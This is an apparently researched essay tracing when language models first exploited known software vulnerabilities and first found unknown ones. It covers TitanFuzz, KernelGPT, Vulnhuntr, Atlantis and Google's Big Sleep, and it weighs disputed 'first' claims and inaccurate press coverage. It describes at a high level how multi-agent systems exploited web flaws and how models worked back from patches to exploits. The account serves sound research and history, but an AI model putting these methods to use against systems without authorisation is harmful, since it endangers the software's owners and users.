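Using a known flaw can mean running an exploit that somebody else wrote, adapting one to a new target, or writing one from a description. For each, the earliest result depends on whether people helped:

| What the AI has to do | Earliest with people helping | Earliest by an agent alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run a ready exploit | Deng and colleagues, August 2023 | Moskal and colleagues, October 2023 |
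| Adapt a public exploit | Zhang and colleagues, October 2023 | Fang and colleagues, April 2024 |
| Write an exploit from a description alone | No clear case | Fang and colleagues, April 2024, if the agent didn't copy |

MIT has the best claim to this milestone under the first definition. GPT-4 had already completed three of the six steps that Deng and colleagues classed as using known exploits, but a person typed the commands. Happe and Cito's loop ran automatically and came two months before MIT's, but it mostly exploited insecure settings and started with access to an account on the machine.

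A group at Virginia Tech was slightly ahead of MIT in adapting an exploit. On October 1, 2023, *How well does LLM generate security tests?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) reported on applications that depended on vulnerable code libraries. A flaw in a library doesn't always endanger the programs built on it, and developers often ignore warnings until someone demonstrates an attack on their own program. The researchers gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, a description of each flaw, the relevant code from the application, and a test that triggered the flaw in the library, then asked it to write a similar test for the application. It wrote tests for all 55 applications, and 24 of the tests worked. The better of two specialized tools produced four working tests.

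When the researchers left out the example test, none of ChatGPT's attempts worked. In October 2023 it could adapt an exploit but, at least in this setup, couldn't write one without an example. ChatGPT also wasn't acting as an agent, since people chose the targets and assembled everything it needed. The Illinois agent fetched its own information and tried its exploits on the target, sometimes over dozens of steps. Even if it started from public exploits, it had to make them work on a particular installation, so it gets credit under the second definition.

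The third definition is the hardest to decide. Illinois has the earliest claim, supported by the fact that at least two of the flaws had no known public exploits. But its agent had access to search and the logs are unpublished, so we can't establish that a description was enough. April 2024 should be the provisional priority date, subject to confirmation if the logs are ever published.

Meeting any of the three definitions is enough for the one-day milestone, so MIT gets the credit for reaching it first, in October 2023. The Illinois paper confirmed the result six months later and extended it considerably. GPT-3.5, the model behind the MIT agent, failed on all 15 of the Illinois flaws, which suggests that exploiting a flaw from a description takes much more ability than picking an exploit from a toolkit.

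### Later evidence

By 2026, there was much better evidence that models could write exploits for known flaws. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on security patches. A patch shows which part of a program changed, so a skilled attacker can work backward from it to the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. Given 18 recent patches to the Firefox browser, the model built eight exploits without human help, each of which let an attacker run code. It also worked from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and in eight cases produced a complete attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

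These are harder targets than most of the Illinois flaws, many of which were in website plugins and small web applications. Anthropic's task was also slightly different, because a patch shows exactly where the fix is but doesn't explain the flaw in words. The company has an interest in showing that its models are powerful, but it also reported the failures. More than half of the patches in each set didn't lead to a working exploit. With their safeguards turned off, Anthropic's publicly available models could also build some exploits, though fewer than Mythos Preview.

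Other tests also indicate that the ability is now general. Epoch AI's *openai accidentally hacked hugging face* cites several independent benchmarks, including ExploitGym, on which the leading models developed exploits for vulnerabilities in real code. The time between a patch's release and its installation has therefore become more dangerous for defenders.

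## Early claims to have found unknown vulnerabilities

A system looking for a zero-day doesn't have the description that an agent exploiting a known flaw usually starts with, and the code may not contain a flaw at all. From December 2022 to late 2024, several groups published results that could count as the first zero-day discovery by a language model. Which was first depends mainly on how much of the discovery the model has to do itself.

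A result should count as zero-day discovery if the maintainers didn't know about the flaw, the flaw matters for security, and the system would probably have missed it without the model. Many early papers counted "bugs", which include wrong answers and harmless crashes, so their totals overstate the number of vulnerabilities.

Models have contributed in three main ways:

- **Helping a fuzzer.** The model writes test inputs, or it writes a harness (also called a fuzz target), a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the software. The fuzzer then does the searching.
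- **Judging a static analyzer's output.** A static analyzer checks code for suspicious patterns without running it. These tools raise many false alarms, and the model decides which alarms are real.
- **Investigating as an agent.** The model reads code or explores a running program, decides what to look at next, and works out for itself where the flaw is.

A person who writes a good fuzzing harness normally gets credit for the bugs it finds, so it would be inconsistent to give a model no credit for helping a fuzzer. This applies even though the model may never look for a flaw itself, which makes it seem odd to say that it discovered one.

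### Fuzzers and analyzers, 2022 to early 2024

The earliest candidate is TitanFuzz, a University of Illinois system that tested PyTorch and TensorFlow, two popular code libraries for building AI models. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers*, Deng, Xia and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's Codex write short programs that used the libraries. A smaller model, InCoder, then rewrote parts of them to produce variations. TitanFuzz ran each program on an ordinary processor and on a graphics chip, and checked for crashes and for results that differed between the two. Older fuzzers struggled with these libraries because a test program has to be valid Python and obey the libraries' own rules. Codex's training data included many such programs.

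TitanFuzz reported 65 bugs. The libraries' developers confirmed 53, of which 41 were new. Most of the confirmed bugs were wrong calculations, which rarely help an attacker. But one bug let a TensorFlow function read memory outside its proper bounds, and TensorFlow's developers labeled it a security vulnerability. The paper doesn't specify whether this bug was among the 41 new ones, but it probably was, since none of the earlier fuzzers in the group's comparison had covered that function. The paper first appeared in December 2022, but these figures come from a March 2023 version, so the bug could have been found at any time up to then.

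Deng and colleagues describe a system earlier than TitanFuzz, called COMFORT, that used GPT-2 to write test programs for JavaScript engines, the parts of browsers that run websites' code. It needed extra training on JavaScript and hand-written rules for producing inputs. Anyone who counts GPT-2 as a large language model would have to check the bugs COMFORT found before crediting TitanFuzz as the first.

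In August 2023, Li, Zhai and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside used a model to judge the output of a static analyzer called UBITect (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis*, 2023). UBITect searches the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for variables that the code uses before giving them a value. Such a variable contains whatever was already in memory, so using it can cause a crash or leak data. UBITect's first pass raises about 140,000 alarms. A slower second pass checks them, but it runs out of time or memory on about 40%.

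The group's system, LLift, gave nearly 1,000 of these unresolved alarms to a language model. For each one, the model identified the function that was supposed to set the variable and worked out what had to be true for the program to go on to use the variable. It then checked whether the function always set the variable in those circumstances. In one example, the kernel reads four numbers from a piece of text and continues only if it has read all four. UBITect raised an alarm because it ignored that check, which ensures that the numbers have values before the kernel uses them.

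LLift cut the number of reports a kernel developer would have had to read from almost 1,000 to 26, and 13 of those were real bugs that nobody had reported. Li and colleagues wrote that they had confirmed the 13 bugs with the Linux community, although in their results they mention only four confirmed patches at that point. Bugs of this kind can be vulnerabilities, but TitanFuzz had stronger evidence for one of its bugs, a security label from the software's maintainers.

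*KernelGPT* (Yang, Zhao and Zhang, January 2024) has much better outside evidence. It used GPT-4 to improve Syzkaller, a widely used fuzzer for the Linux kernel. Syzkaller needs descriptions of the requests that programs can make to the kernel, and experts have to write most of these descriptions by hand. GPT-4 read the kernel's code and wrote the missing descriptions for 532 requests, at a total cost of $34. When it needed to see another function, it named the function and the system fetched the code.

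For one type of network connection, for example, the handwritten descriptions covered receiving messages but not sending them. GPT-4 supplied the missing description, and Syzkaller then found that sending a message could make the kernel access memory past the end of a list. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-23849.

KernelGPT found 24 new bugs. Kernel developers confirmed 21 and fixed 12, and 11 have CVE numbers. These totals come from the version of the paper presented at a conference in 2025, so some of the bugs may have been found after January 2024. Syzkaller couldn't have found any of them with its existing descriptions, so it needed the ones GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 was asked only to describe how to use the code, though, and the fuzzer alone looked for flaws.

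### Ortega's OpenBSD bug

The first known claim that a model found a zero-day by reading the code came from security researcher Alfredo Ortega. On August 17, 2024, he replied to a mailing-list message about DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Ortega (2024), in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, wrote that he had used Mistral-Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, to find a bug in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. The bug was a heap overflow in the kernel, which means that the kernel could write past the end of a block of memory. Ortega linked to a write-up and to his open-source tool, Autokaker.

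His accounts of when he found the bug differ slightly. In the August message, he said he had found it "almost 6 months ago", which would be late February or March. In November, after Google announced that its AI had found a bug in SQLite, he said on X that he had found his in April and published it in June. An Infosecurity Magazine article, reposted as Kowatek's *Google Researchers Claim First Vulnerability Found Using AI*, reported the November account. The difference matters little under the publication rule. The priority date is June 2024 if the write-up's history supports it, and August 17 at the latest, because the message on the public list links to the write-up.

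The evidence for the bug itself is weaker. Neither the message nor the article contains any mention of a reply or fix from OpenBSD's maintainers, or of how many false alarms Ortega had to discard. Discarding them could be a large part of the work. Wheeler (2024), who had helped DARPA with the challenge, replied on the list that the bug was more evidence that language models can find some vulnerabilities, but this comment was not a test of the claim.

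It is also unclear exactly what the model did. The best available description is a summary by Starlog, a secondary source, which reports that Autokaker sends source files to a language model and asks it to look for flaws. If the tool worked that way in early 2024, the model found the bug without a fuzzer or static analyzer to point it to the right place. But it wasn't an agent, because the tool followed a fixed routine rather than letting the model choose what to read next.

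### Unknown to the agent, known to the world

On June 2, 2024, Daniel Kang's group at Illinois posted a paper titled *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. The agent in the group's April paper on one-day vulnerabilities had mostly failed without descriptions of the flaws. The researchers thought a single agent had trouble because it tended to get stuck on the first kind of attack it tried.

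They solved this by dividing the work among several agents. A planning agent explores a website and decides which pages and kinds of flaw look promising. It passes its plan to a manager, which chooses among six other agents and can run one again with information from earlier attempts. Four of the six each handle one kind of web flaw, such as tricking a site into running commands on its database. Another operates the security scanner ZAP, and the last is a generalist. Each has a browser, a terminal, and five or six documents that the researchers collected for it to consult.

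The published version of the paper, by Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026), reports results on 14 flaws in web software. The team of agents, using GPT-4, exploited 42% of them within five tries, and 18% of individual tries succeeded. The April agent, working alone and without descriptions of the flaws, exploited about half as many within five tries. With descriptions, it exploited about 1.8 times as many as the team. ZAP and Metasploit exploited none. When the researchers kept the specialists but called them at random, with no planner or manager, the five-try success rate fell to about a sixth of the full team's rate.

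None of the 14 flaws was a zero-day in the usual sense, because the software's maintainers already knew about them. Each has a CVE entry published between February 1 and May 24, 2024, before the paper came out. The abstract defines zero-day vulnerabilities as those "unknown to the agent ahead of time". The researchers chose flaws disclosed after GPT-4's training data ended, set up the vulnerable software in a sandbox, and checked that the agents didn't look up the answers.

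The study is best classified as one-day exploitation without a description of the flaw. This is harder than the April task and tests much of what discovery requires, since the agents had to locate each flaw. But, as in a capture-the-flag exercise, every target was sure to contain a flaw, because the researchers included only targets they could exploit by hand. The study therefore couldn't measure how often the agents would search in vain or send maintainers false reports.

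One run may have come closer to a real discovery. The agents were attacking flusity-CMS, a website management program with a published flaw that let an attacker insert a script into a page. An agent inserted a script through a different flaw from the one in the CVE record. That flaw would have been a zero-day if the maintainers hadn't known about it. Zhu and colleagues mention this in passing and don't present it as a discovery.

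The paper's title has confused people ever since. Two weeks after the paper appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (2024) that the models "aren't finding new vulnerabilities" and that "zero-days" here meant flaws they hadn't been trained on. His readers argued at length over this use of the term. The abstract he quoted reports 15 flaws, where the current one reports 14, and an improvement of up to 4.5 times over earlier work instead of 4.3.

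Nearly two years later, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) described the Illinois team as exploiting "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities". The vulnerabilities were already published and known, as the CVE numbers listed in the team's own paper show, so the survey credits the team with a milestone that its experiment did not reach.

### Security companies' tools, July to October 2024

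Two security companies used models to look for unpublished flaws. ZeroPath's list of discoveries begins on July 21, 2024, with a flaw in Fonoster Voice Server that exposed files on the server. *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days* (Karger, 2024) lists 19 flaws in all, including some in open-source projects owned by Netflix, Hulu and Salesforce. Three had CVE numbers when the article came out on October 29.

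ZeroPath's tool combines a static analyzer with agents. It first maps which functions in a program call which others, and marks the points that outsiders can reach and the checks that protect them. It then looks for flaws in several ways, such as using static rules to find known patterns of bad code and having agents propose attacks and examine the code to see whether they would work. Another agent looks for reasons why each attack might fail, and a language model estimates its chance of success. The tool doesn't run the program, so it judges whether an attack would work without demonstrating it.

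Ten of the 19 flaws were failures to check permissions. In RAGFlow, a program for building AI applications, one user could delete another's chat history because the program never checked whose history it was. A fuzzer would miss a flaw like this because the program keeps running normally. Karger acknowledged that most of the bugs were simple and that a security researcher reviewing the code could have found them. He didn't report how many false alarms there were, or how much checking people did before the company contacted the maintainers. Schneier on Security's *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* (2024) called the list "anecdotal data" and judged that AIs weren't yet very good at this work but were improving.

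The other company, Protect AI, announced its tool first. Claburn's *Open source LLM tool primed to sniff out Python zero-days* reports that Dan McInerney and Marcello Salvati presented Vulnhuntr at the No Hat security conference in Italy on October 19. Vulnhuntr picks out the files in a Python project that are likely to handle outside input and gives them to Anthropic's Claude. Claude requests more code until it can trace the input through the whole program, then reports any flaw with a confidence rating and a sample exploit.

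Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days* (2024) reported that Vulnhuntr had found more than a dozen zero-days in popular Python projects. The most serious named example was a flaw, since fixed, that let an attacker run code through RAGFlow, the same program in which ZeroPath found eight of its 19. Both ZeroPath and the company behind Vulnhuntr may have been picking fairly easy targets. *Researchers Debut AI Tool That Helps Detect Zero-Days* (Asokan, 2024) reported that Vulnhuntr's results were still inconsistent, though its developers said it raised fewer false alarms.

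Vulnhuntr barely counts as an agent. Claude chose what to read next based on what it had already read, but it couldn't run the program or test its exploits. ZeroPath's agents had more tools for examining code, but they couldn't run the program either.

Protect AI published its findings ten days before ZeroPath. ZeroPath may have found vulnerabilities months before Protect AI did, but it is unclear whether the dates in its list are when it found the flaws or when it reported them. A dated message to Fonoster's maintainers would be enough to support the July date.

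### Google's harnesses and the OpenSSL flaw

The best-documented find of 2024 was a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software that had contained Heartbleed. Google runs a free service, OSS-Fuzz, that fuzzes open-source projects and had already helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities. But a fuzzer tests only the code its harnesses reach, and people had to write the harnesses. In August 2023, the OSS-Fuzz team announced that it was using a language model to write more of them.

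Google divides the job into five steps: drafting a harness, getting it to compile, running it and fixing obvious mistakes, running it for longer and working out what caused any crashes, and fixing the vulnerabilities. In 2023 the model did only the first two. By November 2024 it could do the first four, and its harnesses had reached new code in 272 projects, up from 160 that January. They had also exposed 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. In one project, cJSON, the model's harness exposed a flaw in a function that already had a human-written harness.

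The OpenSSL flaw, CVE-2024-9143, had probably been in the code for two decades. It affected functions for elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects used in encryption. If a program let an outsider supply certain values defining a curve, OpenSSL could read or write memory out of bounds. This could crash the program or possibly let an attacker run code. But according to the CVE description, reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2024-9143*, it is unlikely that any vulnerable application exists, because the usual ways of supplying a curve can't represent the dangerous values. OpenSSL's maintainers rated the flaw low in severity.

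The flaw was therefore not very dangerous, but it is very well documented. The advisory from OpenSSL (2024), published on October 16, dates the report to September 16, names Google's harness-writing system, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, as the source, and credits Viktor Dukhovni with the fix. Five days after the advisory, a member of the Google team publicly credited language models with helping to find the flaw, in a post reproduced by Intruder, a vulnerability-tracking site. The CVE number also means more than most. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, by a group that later searched OpenSSL with its own AI system, describes the project as conservative about assigning CVE numbers and notes that it rejects many reports or fixes the problem quietly.

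Google claimed only that the flaw was "one of the first" that language models had discovered in a critical piece of software. KernelGPT had already used a model in much the same way to find flaws in the Linux kernel, which is at least as critical. Google's work confirmed that result and extended it by covering hundreds of projects and having the model investigate crashes as well as write the code that produced them.

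### The earliest claim for each role

The table gives the first published claim for each role. Ortega's tool has its own row because it doesn't fit any of the three.

| What the model did | Earliest claim | Published | Outside evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote inputs for a fuzzer | TitanFuzz, University of Illinois | December 2022, or March 2023 at the latest | TensorFlow's developers labeled one bug a vulnerability |
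| Wrote descriptions or harnesses for a fuzzer | KernelGPT, University of Illinois | January 2024 | 11 CVE numbers by 2025 |
| Judged a static analyzer's output | LLift, University of California, Riverside | August 2023 | Some confirmed patches, but no security label |
| Read source code in a fixed routine | Alfredo Ortega, OpenBSD | June 2024 by his account, August 2024 at the latest | None found |
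| Investigated as an agent, without confirmation | Kang's group at Illinois, one flaw on a live website | February 2024 | None; the group withheld the site's name |
| Investigated as an agent, with confirmation | Protect AI's Vulnhuntr | October 2024 | A fix in RAGFlow |

If any of these roles is enough, TitanFuzz reached the milestone first. MIT gets credit for one-days by the same reasoning. TitanFuzz's credit is provisional because it depends on a single bug that was probably new and a date that could be up to three months too early.

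However, most people who hear that an AI "found a zero-day" will imagine an agent, and the claim in the last row is much less certain than the one in the first. ZeroPath could displace Protect AI if there were better evidence for ZeroPath's dates. Team Atlanta, a competitor in DARPA's challenge, reported a bug in SQLite in August 2024, which would predate Vulnhuntr's findings if Team Atlanta's system worked as an agent. The Big Sleep agent from Google Project Zero (2024) and Google DeepMind found another SQLite bug in early October, before Vulnhuntr's announcement, but Google didn't publish it until November 1.

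## The two SQLite bugs of 2024 and Google's claim to be first

SQLite is a free database engine that developers build into other programs, and it is among the most widely deployed in the world. In 2024, two AI systems each found a previously unknown bug in it. The first was Atlantis, which a university-led group called Team Atlanta had entered in a US government competition that summer. The second was Google's agent Big Sleep. Google announced Big Sleep's find on November 1 with a carefully worded claim to be first, and mentioned Team Atlanta's bug in the next sentence. The order of events is therefore undisputed, but people disagree over whether the wording of the claim fairly excludes the earlier bug.

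### The AI Cyber Challenge

The competition was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC, which the agency announced in August 2023 and ran with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a spiritual successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge, which Mayhem won in 2016. AIxCC systems had to find and patch flaws in the source code of real open-source software, whereas the earlier contest used custom programs. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic gave every semifinal team access to AI tools, according to The Record.

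The semifinal ended at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. The organizers had planted flaws in five pieces of software: SQLite, the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, and the Java programs Jenkins and Apache Tika. They ran about 40 systems on them. DARPA (2024) reported on August 11 that the systems had together found 22 of the planted flaws and patched 15. They had also found one real bug, in SQLite. Seven teams won $2 million each and a place in the 2025 final, which Team Atlanta won.

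To score, a system had to supply an input that triggered the flaw, usually by crashing the program, so that the organizers could check it automatically. The organizers also supplied the harnesses. Both rules favored fuzzing. Unplanted bugs earned no points, so the SQLite bug didn't help Team Atlanta qualify, according to a footnote in its *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*.

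### What Atlantis found

The bug was in the part of SQLite that searches text. A user setting up a search can choose options, each of which needs a name and a value, but SQLite didn't check that the value was there. If it was missing, SQLite read one place past the end of the list. It had already set that memory to zeros, which it then treated as an empty address, or null pointer. Trying to use the null pointer crashed the program but did nothing worse. The same mistake could leak data in other contexts, according to *ATLANTIS*, the team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

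The bug's dates are unusually well documented because the organizers reported it themselves. They posted *Crash in FTS5 Module* (AIxCC Reporting, 2024) on SQLite's public forum on August 6, noting that the code still contained the bug as of July 31. SQLite's developers fixed it the day it was reported, and the fix was in an official release by August 14. Trail of Bits (2024), a security company with a rival system in the final, acknowledged the find on August 12. On August 16, Wheeler announced it on the mailing list where Alfredo Ortega replied with his own OpenBSD bug.

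Atlantis also wrote a patch in about 15 minutes, including the time to build and test the program. Several language-model agents drafted and refined it, and a separate checker tested the results. For comparison, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the crash details, the faulty code and a simple prompt asking for a patch. Claude's patch prevented the crash but left the program reading past the end of the list. GPT-4o's patch fixed only one of the two affected options. Atlantis's patch dealt with both problems. SQLite's developers wrote their own patch, which at first added checks to two other functions that already had them.

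### Did a language model find it?

Team Atlanta described Atlantis as a system built on language models that imitates how experienced researchers audit code, with help from traditional program analysis tools. The team didn't say which part of Atlantis had found the SQLite bug. In their report a year later, Kim and colleagues credited only the team's "automated bug-finding approach".

A second post from August 2024 gives reason to doubt that a language model found the bug. Team Atlanta wrote that it had originally planned to rely on language models and static analysis, and had begun training models on past bugs and their fixes. When the organizers explained that every bug found had to come with an input that caused a crash, the team concluded that the rule strongly discouraged using language models to find bugs, and turned to fuzzing. Later decisions about harnesses made some of its language-model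 components unnecessary. At the end of the post, the team said it looked forward to exploring how to add language models or other machine learning to its system.

These accounts are hard to reconcile. Language models may have written the patch and perhaps some of the test inputs, while a fuzzer produced the crash. SQLite's developers and Google had already fuzzed the program heavily, so something about Atlantis was probably different, but the difference could have been the organizers' harness rather than a language model. The logs of the run would show what role the language models played.

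The evidence that Atlantis worked without human help is much better. The organizers ran the systems in a restricted environment, and Team Atlanta didn't know that SQLite would be a target, so nobody on the team could have pointed Atlantis toward the right code or thrown out its false alarms. Few other claims of autonomy from this period are backed by an outside observer.

### Project Naptime

The work that led Google to SQLite began in mid-2023 at Project Zero, its team of researchers who look for zero-days. In a project called Naptime, they worked on giving a language model the tools and working methods of a human bug hunter. Glazunov and Brand (2024) published the first results in June 2024.

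Glazunov and Brand were responding partly to CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta on which models had done badly. The model saw the source code of a small program and had to reply with an input that would break it. It couldn't reason first or try anything out. Glazunov and Brand thought this made the tests unrealistically hard and could cause people to overlook a real advance in ability.

Naptime's agent could look up any function in the code, write scripts to build complicated inputs, and use a debugger to watch the program run. When it reported success, separate software checked that the program had crashed. The researchers ran the agent several times on each problem because models were inefficient at exploring more than one idea in a single attempt.

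On tests involving buffer overflows, the kind of bug that Ortega reported in OpenBSD, the best score rose from 0.05 with one attempt to 1.00 with ten or more. Google based its claim of an up to 20-fold improvement on this increase. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in a single attempt with Naptime, but only 0.20 in 20 attempts without it. The tools and the room to reason therefore mattered more than the extra attempts.

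The other result was on harder memory-corruption tests, where the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. That score was inflated because many of the test programs could be crashed in an easy way that Meta hadn't intended. After the researchers fixed this, the best score with 20 attempts was 0.58.

Glazunov and Brand were cautious about what the scores meant for real software. Each test program was small and certain to contain a bug, whereas much of a researcher's work is deciding where to look. They thought such tools had to improve substantially before they could make a meaningful difference to researchers' daily work.

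### Big Sleep and the second bug

Naptime became Big Sleep when researchers from Google DeepMind joined the project. According to Google Project Zero, the team chose SQLite for its first large test on real software because Team Atlanta had found a bug in it, and they hoped to find a more serious one.

The team used variant analysis, which starts from a known flaw and looks for similar ones. Attackers often find this worthwhile because developers may fix one mistake and leave a similar one elsewhere. The known flaw also gives an agent a starting point. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite and removed the trivial ones by hand. They then showed the agent a change and the developers' description of it, and asked it to look for related problems in the current code.

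The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to the way SQLite plans certain searches. The agent suspected that SQLite might now mishandle some search conditions, and tried to adapt a test the developers had included with the change. The test failed because it needed an extension that the agent's copy of SQLite didn't have, so the agent searched the code for a substitute and picked a feature that generates a series of numbers. That feature had a bug only loosely related to the original change, and the agent's tests eventually triggered it, causing a crash. The agent had been vague about what it was looking for until then, but it worked out the cause of the crash and wrote an accurate report.

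The faulty code used a column's number to choose a slot in a short list in memory. But SQLite sometimes uses −1 instead of a column number to refer to a row's identifier. The code didn't allow for this, so it could write to memory just before the list, an error called a stack buffer underflow. In Google's tests, this could corrupt an address the program was about to use, which might let an attacker take control.

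Google reported the bug in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. CXSecurity's *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow* (2024), a copy of Google's bug report, gives a 90-day disclosure deadline of January 7, 2025, so Google filed the report on about October 9. The bug was probably only weeks old. A comment in SQLite's source code shows that the developers extended the relevant feature on August 22, and Google found that an older version of the faulty function didn't have the bug. If the bug was that new, Atlantis couldn't have found it in the semifinal.

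Google's account leaves out how many changes the agent examined, how many runs failed, and how many false alarms the researchers discarded. The agent did the investigation itself, but readers cannot tell how often such investigations succeeded.

### Would fuzzing have found it?

The bug was easy to trigger once someone knew about it, so the researchers checked why fuzzing hadn't found it. The harness that OSS-Fuzz used for SQLite left out the number-generating feature, and another harness contained the older version of the function, so neither could have found the bug.

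The researchers then ran AFL, a well-known fuzzer, on the same program they had given the agent. They made sure AFL's starting inputs included the relevant keywords. AFL hadn't found the bug after 150 CPU-hours.

This was a modest test, since a single processor core can do 150 hours of work in just over six days and OSS-Fuzz tests some projects for far longer. The researchers acknowledged that AFL is poorly suited to database commands, because most of its random changes produce commands that SQLite rejects immediately. They thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

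### The claim, term by term

Google's team believed that its find was "the first public example of an AI agent" discovering a memory-safety flaw that was previously unknown, exploitable, and in widely used real-world software. Each of these terms excludes something, as a comparison with earlier finds shows:

| Find | Published | Did a language-model agent find it? | Memory-safety bug? | Could it give an attacker control? |
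| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KernelGPT, Linux kernel | January 2024 | No, a fuzzer did, using the model's descriptions | Yes | Not shown |
| Ortega, OpenBSD | August 2024 at the latest | No, the model followed a fixed routine | Yes | Possibly, but no known confirmation |
| Atlantis, SQLite | August 2024 | Unclear | Yes | No, it only caused a crash |
| Google's harness-writing system, OpenSSL | October 16, 2024 | No, a fuzzer did, using the model's harness | Yes | Possibly, but very unlikely in practice |
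| Vulnhuntr, RAGFlow | October 19, 2024 | Barely, since it couldn't run the program | No | Yes |
| Big Sleep, SQLite | November 1, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Probably, in some builds |

**Public** is a limit on every first in this field, and it doesn't exclude any of the finds in the table.

The term **AI agent** excludes the most rivals to Google's claim. Without it, KernelGPT, Ortega's bug, and the OpenSSL flaw that another Google team had announced 16 days earlier would also be candidates for first. The term fits Big Sleep well, because it chose what to read, ran the program, and changed its approach when a test failed. People had chosen SQLite and given the agent a starting point, but they hadn't known about the bug it found. Whether the term fits Atlantis depends on what its language models did.

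**Previously unknown** describes every find in the table. It excludes the Illinois group's work on "zero-day" vulnerabilities, because those flaws were new only to the agents.

The term **memory-safety** excludes the flaws that Vulnhuntr and ZeroPath found in web software. It covers Team Atlanta's bug, because the underlying mistake was reading past the end of a list. Google called that bug a null-pointer dereference, but this describes the resulting crash.

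SQLite is **widely used**, but the code that contained Google's bug was much less so. No official release had included the bug. The affected feature is also on by default only in SQLite's command-line program, not in the library that developers build into their own software, so the bug report described the impact as limited. Team Atlanta's bug had probably reached users. The day after the organizers reported it, a forum member found that it also crashed SQLite's command-line program for Windows.

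### The argument over "exploitable"

Critics objected online that Team Atlanta's bug met every other condition, so Google's claim depended on the word "exploitable". They argued that a flaw that lets someone crash a program, as Team Atlanta's did, is also exploitable, because the standard system for rating vulnerabilities gives a program's availability the same standing as the secrecy and integrity of its data. They also thought it odd for Google to claim a first with a bug in unreleased code when the earlier bug was in software people were using.

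Some critics went further and argued that neither bug was exploitable, because an attacker would have to send their own SQLite commands, and anyone able to do that could probably do serious damage anyway. This argument is less convincing, since badly written websites sometimes let visitors insert commands into a database, and a memory-safety bug could turn that limited access into control of the whole machine.

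The comparison with crashes is a better argument, but it uses "exploitable" too broadly. An attacker who crashes a database interrupts a service until somebody restarts it, while one who takes control can steal or alter the data, or move on to other machines. Team Atlanta itself concluded that its bug could only cause a crash, because of the way SQLite clears memory. The two bugs were therefore different in a way that mattered, and it was reasonable for Google to point this out.

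However, Google had less evidence that the bug was exploitable than its announcement implied. The bug report called the flaw only "likely exploitable", depending on the SQLite build, and Google didn't publish a working exploit. The agent had demonstrated only a crash, because its copy of SQLite included extra checks for developers and one of these stopped the program before the dangerous write. Google's researchers seem to have worked out for themselves what would happen without the check. Each AI system had produced an input that made SQLite stop, but people provided most of the evidence that one of the bugs was exploitable.

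Google did state all the qualifiers on its claim, credited Team Atlanta with both the earlier bug and the choice of target, and described its own results as "highly experimental". Hanqing Zhao, who led the Team Atlanta group that found the earlier bug, told Georgia Tech that the team was "thrilled" to have inspired Google's work.

Google's claim is probably true as worded. The critics concentrated on one term that might exclude Team Atlanta, but "AI agent" may exclude it too. If logs showed that a language model had led Atlantis to the bug, Team Atlanta would have the earliest confirmed zero-day found by an agent, about ten weeks before Vulnhuntr's. Google's would still be the first found by an agent that could probably give an attacker control. Without such logs, the earliest confirmed claim belongs to Vulnhuntr if reading code is enough to make a system an agent, or to Big Sleep if an agent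 must also test its ideas by running the program.

### What the headlines left out

Several news reports dropped the qualifiers that made Google's claim defensible. Infosecurity Magazine's headline said that Google's researchers claimed the first vulnerability found using AI, but they had not claimed this, and TitanFuzz had found one at least 20 months earlier. IT Brew (2024) summed up the news as "It's a first, Google says". *Google's Big Sleep AI Tool Finds Zero-Day Vulnerability* (Doyle, 2024) called the discovery a first for AI-driven vulnerability detection in real-world software, which Google's announcement about OpenSSL had already contradicted.

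ITPro's headline described the zero-day as "in the wild", a phrase that security researchers normally use for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The article quoted Google's full claim, but also paraphrased it as the first time such a system had detected a memory-safety bug, leaving out "exploitable", the word at the center of the dispute with Team Atlanta's supporters.

SecurityWeek's headline, *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*, was more careful and didn't claim a first. But someone who read only the headline wouldn't know how little fuzzing Google had done, or that the usual harnesses couldn't reach the bug.

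On Team Atlanta's side, Georgia Tech's news item also simplified, describing Atlantis as a large language model when language models were only one part of a collection of tools. Google's later wording was more modest than most of the coverage. In July 2025, Google's *A summer of security* called the SQLite bug Big Sleep's "first real-world security vulnerability", which claims a first only for Big Sleep.

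## From single bugs to many bugs and working exploits

Big Sleep's 2024 find in SQLite was a single bug, and Google didn't publish a working exploit for it. Two milestones remained. One is for a single system to find dozens of unknown vulnerabilities in software people use, and for someone outside the group behind it to agree that they are serious. The other is to turn an unknown bug into a working exploit.

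The security company XBOW has the best claim to being the first to find many bugs with AI, in June 2025. It was probably also the first to use AI to produce working exploits for previously unknown flaws in websites. Memory-safety bugs are usually much harder to exploit, and the earliest well-documented case of AI exploiting them is an experiment that the security researcher Sean Heelan published in January 2026.

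### Why a crash is not an exploit

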